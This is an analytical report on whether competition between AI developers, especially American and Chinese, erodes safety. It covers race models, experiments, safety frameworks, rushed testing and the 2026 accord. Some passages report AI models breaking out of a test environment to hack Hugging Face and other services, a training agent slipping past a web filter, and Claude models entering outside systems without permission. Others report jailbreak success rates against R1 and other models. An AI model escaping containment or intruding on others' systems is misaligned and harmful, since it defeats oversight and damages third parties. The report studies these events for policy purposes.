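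Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is dangerous, but the table only partly supports this. Teams are always safest when they know no one's capabilities, including their own. But when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, the risk is 67% if two teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which making capabilities public usually lowers the risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

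American and Chinese developers are somewhere between the last two rows of the table. They can learn a good deal about each other's released AI models from benchmarks and open models, but little about unreleased ones. Because the race models differ on which row is safer, they give no clear reason for either side to hide or reveal more.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a similar idea to two rival economies. In its model, each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of capability. Both economies therefore cut safety to the minimum. But this result follows directly from the security formula, which leaves out accidents. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting safety also puts a team at risk of losing everything, which stops the leader from cutting further.

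### When does racing harm the racers?

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues model a race in which two developers choose at each of many steps whether to be safe or unsafe. Each step brings a little income, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Being unsafe is faster, by a factor of 1.5 in their main example, and saves the cost of precautions, but it can lead to a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of steps on which the developer was unsafe.

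In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income earned during the race. Suppose a developer that is always unsafe has a 50% chance of a setback. The table shows one developer's average payoff per step, as a fraction of what it would get if it developed safely and had the prize to itself.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer always safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer always unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

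Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But if both are unsafe, each gets 0.375, less than the 0.5 each would get if both were safe. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma exists only at some levels of risk. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only if they avoid a setback, so they do better as long as the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. When Han and colleagues let developers copy whichever strategy earns more, safe conduct spreads by itself once the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off safe, but unsafe conduct takes over. If being unsafe doubled a developer's speed, this range would be 50% to 83%.

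In the upper part of that range, above about 67%, a developer that expects its rival to be safe earns more by being safe too, so the two could stay safe if each trusted the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states. Both also examine when self-interest could favour restraint.

More competitors make the problem worse. With several developers, at least one is likely to act unsafely and win, so there are no longer any conditions under which safe conduct spreads on its own.

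In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize. Developers that start by taking precautions and then copy their rival's last move do well, because they avoid setbacks without letting an unsafe rival take advantage of them for long. When the risk is low, too much caution can even leave developers worse off, and Han and colleagues suggest that governments should then encourage risk-taking.

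That advice is only as good as its measure of welfare, which is the racers' average payoff. Han and colleagues find that their results for short races still hold when a setback also hurts the other racers, but they don't count harm to people outside the race. If a 20% chance of a setback also meant a 20% chance of an attack on a country's hospitals, the racers might still gain by taking the risk, and the advice would still be to take it.

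### What people did in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online for money. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company, and both chose "safe" or "unsafe" in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5.

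Playing unsafe also earned more points straight away. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had always played unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Playing unsafe half the time halved that chance. The loser always kept the points from the rounds.

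| Highest chance of a setback | Expected points each if both are always safe | Expected points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

In the 90% group, players chose unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who were always safe would have earned more than eight times as much as two who were always unsafe.

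Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would act more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, including the one in the paper's title. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence, because someone who checks many patterns is likely to find a few by chance.

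The result about falling behind is especially fragile. After both players had chosen safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe than players who were ahead. The p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.113 in another. After players had themselves chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

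There is stronger evidence that players respond to a rival's last move. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were roughly twice as high if a rival had done so in the previous round, and the link was clear in all four versions that included the rival's last move. It was weaker in the analysis planned in advance, where the p-value was 0.057, just over the usual 0.05 threshold. The pattern fits other repeated games, in which many people treat others as they were last treated. If governments and companies behave at all similarly, one side's visible shortcut on safety could prompt the other to take one, even when neither is behind.

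The experiment can't show that competition made people careless, because everyone had a rival. In each round an unsafe choice paid at least 2.4 times as much as a safe one, whatever the rival did, so players might have chosen it without any race. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, and players might have been more careful if it could also have ruined their rival or thousands of strangers. The stakes were also tiny, with a bonus of at most £5.

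### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for people. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did.

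The models did not all respond the same way to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last. But when the prompt described its company's chief as very willing to take risks, it chose the unsafe option more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). That description, a sentence or two long, affected its choices more than its position in the race did.

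It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. The larger models probably do better. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the choice of letter could change how the same small model played. A model that picks the action labelled "safe" may be responding to the word rather than the risk. We can learn little from these results about how a company or government would behave, but they are a good reason not to use language models as stand-ins for either.

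### Rivals within one country

American developers also race against one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in one country during the period when AI begins to speed up its own development. That period runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Delay is a precaution in the model because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later step less dangerous.

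Two things push the developers to go too fast. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its chances. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger before a developer will accept it:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly interest rate, which measures the cost of getting profits later. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's example, this comes to 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. A rule that binds all three developers alike needs to cover only the interest, 0.25%. So racing developers reject many delays that would benefit all of them.

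| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

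The figures in the first row are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The comparisons between rows are more informative, and they still hold with a much lower estimate of the danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule cuts it to about 4%. In that case, less of the difference comes from competition for the prize and more from the harm that developers ignore.

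The results depend heavily on safety research progressing during the extra time. If it made no progress, a slower pace would only extend the time dangerous models were in use. The racing developers would not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three developers adopted the rule's pace, the other two would cut their spending on capability only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%.

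Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. If every developer had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, all three would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If they also had to follow a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%. Six American AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits in September 2026, but Gan doubts for this reason that it will slow the race.

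Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace set by the common rule if they published all their findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Chinese developers share some of their work by releasing open models, but a company that waits months to release a model still gets a head start.

The model's main weakness as a guide to policy is that it leaves out foreign rivals. If the US government restricted only American developers, Chinese ones might react like the two unrestricted developers in Gan's example, slowing a little or not at all. But they have less computing power, so they would add less to the danger than an equally equipped rival would.

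### Do dearer chips make AI safer?

Safety research, capability research and paying customers all use the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. A change in chip prices could therefore affect safety as well as the speed of development, and it isn't obvious in which direction.

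Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can also make its AI harder to keep safe. In the model, α measures how much extra computing power improves safety, β measures how much it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β.

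Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the computing power doubles performance. A developer has a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 3 to 1. Chips then become cheap enough that the developer can use four times as much computing power for both purposes.

- If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 2.1 to 1, a 68% chance. The extra safety work does not keep up with the more dangerous model.
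- If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.2 to 1, an 81% chance.

This leaves out changes in how the developer divides its spending, but Jensen and colleagues find the same direction when they include them. They note that far less research has been done on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence which side of the line current AI falls on. θ can even be negative. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed often, so its maker has to improve safety and performance together.

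American export controls make chips more expensive for only one side, which has a different effect from a general price rise. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer gets computing power cheaply enough, the chance of a disaster falls almost to zero, because its rivals can't keep up and it can win while still spending plenty on safety. A smaller advantage can make a disaster more likely, because the rivals are still close enough to compete. Even with a very large advantage, the risk falls this far only if the favoured developer wants nothing more than to win. If it also values having better AI sooner for its own sake, it will keep spending on performance after its rivals have dropped out.

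In this model, a government is often wrong to help even the more careful developer, because a modest advantage for that developer leads its rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer can't always make up for the added danger. Helping is reliably better only when the rival thinks safety is far easier than the careful developer does, and when only the winner can cause a disaster. An American official who wants to widen the lead on the grounds that Chinese developers are less careful would therefore need to show that they are much less careful. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by proof, so there may be exceptions.

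### How well do the assumptions fit the United States and China?

Most of these models assume that coming first is worth far more than coming second. Trump describes the race that way, but the Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, where a delay of a few months matters little. In Han and colleagues' terms, Washington seems to think it is in a short race, and Beijing acts as if it were in a long one. Their model assumes both racers are in the same kind of race, so it doesn't cover cases where they disagree about which kind it is. If Washington believes the race is short, that alone could still make American developers hurry.

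Copying also makes first place less valuable. A Chinese developer that can match an American model within six to nine months loses only some revenue and influence by coming second. This would change if AI sped up its own development so much that a lead of a few months kept growing. Developers would then be under the most pressure to cut precautions just as their models became most dangerous.

Enmity is the harm a country expects from a rival's AI that works exactly as intended. Nobody can measure it, but the definition helps to show what would reduce it. An American who fears that China would use such an AI to dominate other countries has high enmity even if Chinese engineers are extremely careful. Shared safety research would do little to reassure that person, but credible limits on what the winner could do with its AI would do more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing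 technology and merging rival projects, but the last two are hard to imagine while the United States restricts chip sales to China.

Competition is unlikely to weaken every precaution equally. Testing and delay slow development, but security against theft helps a leader keep its lead, so a race might even increase it. The models also leave out this difference, because they treat all precautions as one thing that slows development.

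In all the models, developers have some idea of the danger, and in most they agree about it. Real developers disagree widely. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible will skip expensive precautions whether or not it has a rival. Evidence that convinced it otherwise could improve safety more than slowing the race would.

The closest rival of a leading American developer is usually another American developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the gap to the next team limits the leader's safety, whatever country that team is in. If OpenAI is one month ahead of Anthropic and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer, it has more reason to hurry because of Anthropic, unless its enmity towards the Chinese developer is more than eight times its enmity towards Anthropic. An agreement with China would not remove the pressure from American rivals, although it would remove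 one of the main arguments against regulating American developers.

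## Have developers cut safety because of rivals?

American developers have sometimes shortened tests or weakened safety promises because of rivals. In the best-documented cases of rushed testing, the rival was another American company. Developers mention China more often as a reason not to slow down. Contrary to what a simple theory of racing would predict, OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in 2026, and Anthropic did not follow.

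### Promises that depend on competitors

The leading American developers publish safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities, describe how they test for them and commit to safeguards for models that have them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three later added wording about what happens if competitors are less careful.

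OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could, for example, help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A Critical model could, for example, break into many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model even during development, and must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

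OpenAI (2023) made no exception for competition in its first framework, but it added one in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions.

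These conditions would let OpenAI cut safety only after a rival had done so, and if every developer kept to the same rule, none could cut first. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This less conspicuous passage may matter more, because a rival's careless release could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary decision, with no public announcement.

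The clause does not mention China. But people who download an open model can run it without its developer monitoring them, so a Chinese open model with High capability would be an obvious trigger for the clause.

Google DeepMind (2025) attached fewer conditions. In the second version of its framework, it wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds a new set of capability levels to track. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this version an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. Outsiders might not notice if Google relaxed a safeguard because of a rival.

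Anthropic's wording has changed the most. In 2023 it committed to pausing training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models. It said it might loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a footnote, much like OpenAI's later clause, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

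In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI call this the policy's most significant update yet. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, TIME reported. It also promises to delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This promise would not oblige it to delay at the same level of risk if they thought it was behind. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but it now has far fewer obligations to do so.

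### Did competition change Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic itself partly blamed "heightened competition" and also cited a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Companies normally deny that they have weakened safety under pressure, so the admission deserves some weight.

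Competition is also a more flattering explanation than some others. A pause would have cost Anthropic revenue even if it had no rivals. The old policy had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If it couldn't tell whether stronger safeguards were required, it had reason to rewrite the rule regardless of competition. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the story but doesn't seem wrong.

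Anthropic's statement did not name the competitors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pointed to China a month earlier. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he couldn't simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if the United States stopped selling those adversaries chips, the contest would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could work it out.

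That seems optimistic, because a deal between Amodei and Hassabis would leave out OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which are all American. Amodei was also campaigning for stricter export controls, so he had a reason to stress China's part in the problem. But he may well be right that a Chinese rival is harder to bargain with, even if it is further behind.

### Rushed tests and late reports

The best-documented case of a developer rushing a safety test because of a rival's schedule involves two American companies, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google. Safety staff had nine days to assess the model and worked 20-hour days. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that a later analysis found the model too persuasive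 by OpenAI's internal standards, although OpenAI rated it within the permitted range in its published report. The company told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper said OpenAI was under pressure to stay ahead of Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster.

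Automation could explain part of the difference. A test that software finishes in a day may be as good as one that took a person a month. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week is too short unless automation also speeds up that kind of open-ended search.

Google had felt the same pressure from OpenAI earlier. Companies rarely put in writing that a competitor has changed their tolerance for risk, but in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times obtained a presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products.

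The clearest sign of a Chinese company affecting an American release schedule came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model caused a sensation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases", but did not say which ones. Within a week OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It published the agent's safety report about three weeks later. The late report is consistent with a rushed launch, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped a test because of DeepSeek.

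Late reports were common that year:

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None at launch |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | About six weeks later |

Google told TechCrunch that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A company can test a model thoroughly and still be slow to write up the results, so the delays are weaker evidence of haste than the testers' accounts. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this law and the European Union's code of practice. California's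 maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies this size. But the law applies to all the large American developers, so publishing on time puts none of them at a disadvantage to the others.

Anthropic has had lapses too. It acknowledged finishing a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, a delay it said had allowed better testing, and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The timing suggests that the coming release influenced the change, but it doesn't show that a rival influenced the release date.

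Two 2026 reports about OpenAI are similarly inconclusive. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times found that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). If true, both reports suggest that safety had a low priority, but a company can neglect safety for reasons unrelated to competition, such as saving money or overconfidence.

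### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer.

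OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, and it said the stricter security had delayed frontier research.

OpenAI may still have done less than its framework required. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it let some training and testing of Astra continue under its strictest controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring a slowdown. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on two judgements that it made itself: whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and whether the new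 controls were good enough for a Critical model.

The second pause began after September 20, when an agent in training that was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

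The two pauses totalled about 25 days, not counting the longer delay to the largest run. That is 9–14% of American developers' six-to-nine-month lead over Chinese ones, so OpenAI could stop without much fear of China overtaking it. Its American rivals were a more serious threat. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. By late September, however, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without permission.

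The pauses are good evidence that a developer in a close race will sometimes stop. But OpenAI stopped only after its models had attacked other companies, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, new regulation or a worse accident inside its own network. That fits the formal models, in which developers take more care when they expect a setback to hurt them. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that had not yet caused harm, or one that would mostly harm other people.

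### Support for a slower pace

The companies' leaders have become more willing to talk about slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". Axios reported that the frontier companies joined in signing a public letter called Pacing the Frontier, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for developers to act collectively, with governments supporting them by changing developers' incentives and helping with monitoring.

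Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence. A developer trapped in a race would make them because it would slow down if the others did, but so would a developer that had no intention of slowing down and wanted to look responsible. Altman's decision to delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions" is somewhat stronger evidence, since it postponed a large source of money. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

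### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

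- They monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it helps with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or hacks systems by itself.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

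The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though its measures could later become law. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". There is no penalty for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

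At least one signatory has since acted on the third layer. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI may have planned this before the accord, so it is hard to know how much difference signing made.

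The accord would make companies less tempted to skip a test because a competitor skips it, if each company believed the others were complying. Without published audits, they have little basis for believing that. The accord also does not limit how fast anyone may train or release a model, and no Chinese company signed it.

### The antitrust suit

Leaving the pace of AI development out of the accord also reduced its legal risk. On September 18, eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported.

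American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a classic violation. Subscribers could argue that a slowdown means paying the same price for a worse product. To win, they would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, not just that several executives independently said they would like to slow down. If the companies did agree on a pause, the suit would be much more dangerous to them, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

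Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule barring members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument, holding that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for safety. AI developers who agreed to train more slowly would face a similar objection. An agreement on testing standards would be easier to defend because it needn't reduce what anyone produces.

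Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, according to the Associated Press, whereas Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though that doesn't stop private lawsuits. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law would be much less of an obstacle to a slowdown required by Congress than to a voluntary one, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

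### How Chinese developers compare

China has legally required companies to test chatbots before release for longer than American companies have had to publish their risk assessments. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. People must check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% of those must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

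These tests can delay a release, and a company can't skip them to catch up with a rival. But they deal mainly with political content, discrimination and privacy. The standard advises companies to pay attention to long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but doesn't require a specific test for them. A Chinese model may therefore go through more official checks than an American one but less testing for the catastrophic risks that American frameworks cover.

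In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses before release, and be more open about their safety work. Like the White House Accord, these commitments carry no penalties.

Published frameworks are rarer in China. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies. The list predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Z.AI, a Chinese developer, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. The main Chinese equivalent comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that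 no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models and found none that had crossed a red line.

Outside tests have usually found Chinese models easier to misuse, though the margin has varied widely. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and all 50 succeeded. The success rate was 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a later version of R1 using a common method of bypassing safeguards. The model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models that CAISI chose for comparison.

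The choice of American models explains much of the contrast between the two studies. Cisco included Llama, an open model that did almost as badly as R1. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on CAISI's own servers, so its results leave out any filters DeepSeek adds to its service. This is a fair test of what someone could do with the downloaded model, but a poor guide to how well DeepSeek protects the users of its app. CAISI is also part of a government competing with China, although its results agree with Cisco's on how weak R1's safeguards were.

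The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies mostly on their published policies and practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C or C+. The Chinese companies Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba received about a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. The low grades of xAI and Meta would be hard to explain if the race with the United States were the main reason for weak safety practices in China.

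One possible explanation is that all five were behind the leaders and felt they had less time, although the experimental evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weak. They might also have expected their models to be less dangerous, or had managers who cared less about these risks. Openness probably matters too, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Meta had all released open models, whose safeguards users can remove. There is no Chinese counterpart to the accounts from OpenAI's testers, so outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese developer shortened its tests because of an American launch or a domestic rival's.

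### What would settle the question

The known cases alone are not enough to tell how much safety work rivalry has prevented. Most of them come from leaks and official disclosures, so a company that talks openly about its lapses can look worse than one that hides them. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o if Google had not had a conference the next day. Investors, customers and the cost of idle chips also push companies to release quickly, and a developer without rivals would still feel some of that pressure.

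The most useful data would be the testing time for every major release, alongside rivals' release dates. For each model, researchers would need the date testers first got a near-final version, the number of testers and hours, the computing power used and any tests dropped. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to release a model. They would have to account for automated testing and for how much more capable the new model is, because a minor update needs less testing than a new generation.

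Even with full records, the small number of releases would make it hard to detect whether rivals affect testing time. Suppose testing times typically vary by about 20 days around the average, and a rival's imminent launch cuts them by 10 days on average. Researchers would need about 63 releases under pressure and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If three developers each made ten major releases a year, reaching that total of 126 would take more than four years.

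Surprise launches would give clearer evidence. Companies often know roughly when a competitor will release a model and plan around it, so a short testing period may reflect a schedule set months earlier. Few people expected R1 to attract so much attention. If OpenAI's records showed that it had planned four weeks of testing for a model and cut that to two in the days after R1 appeared, that would be strong evidence that Chinese competition had shortened the testing. Comparing surprise launches by Chinese and American companies would show whose launches developers react to more.

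The companies already hold most of these records. Auditors working under the White House Accord could collect them in a standard form and publish them after a delay, so that rivals learn nothing useful about upcoming products. The antitrust suit might reveal some sooner. If it reaches the exchange of evidence, the subscribers' lawyers will want internal messages about release dates, and the companies may want to produce them to prove how hard they compete.

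## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

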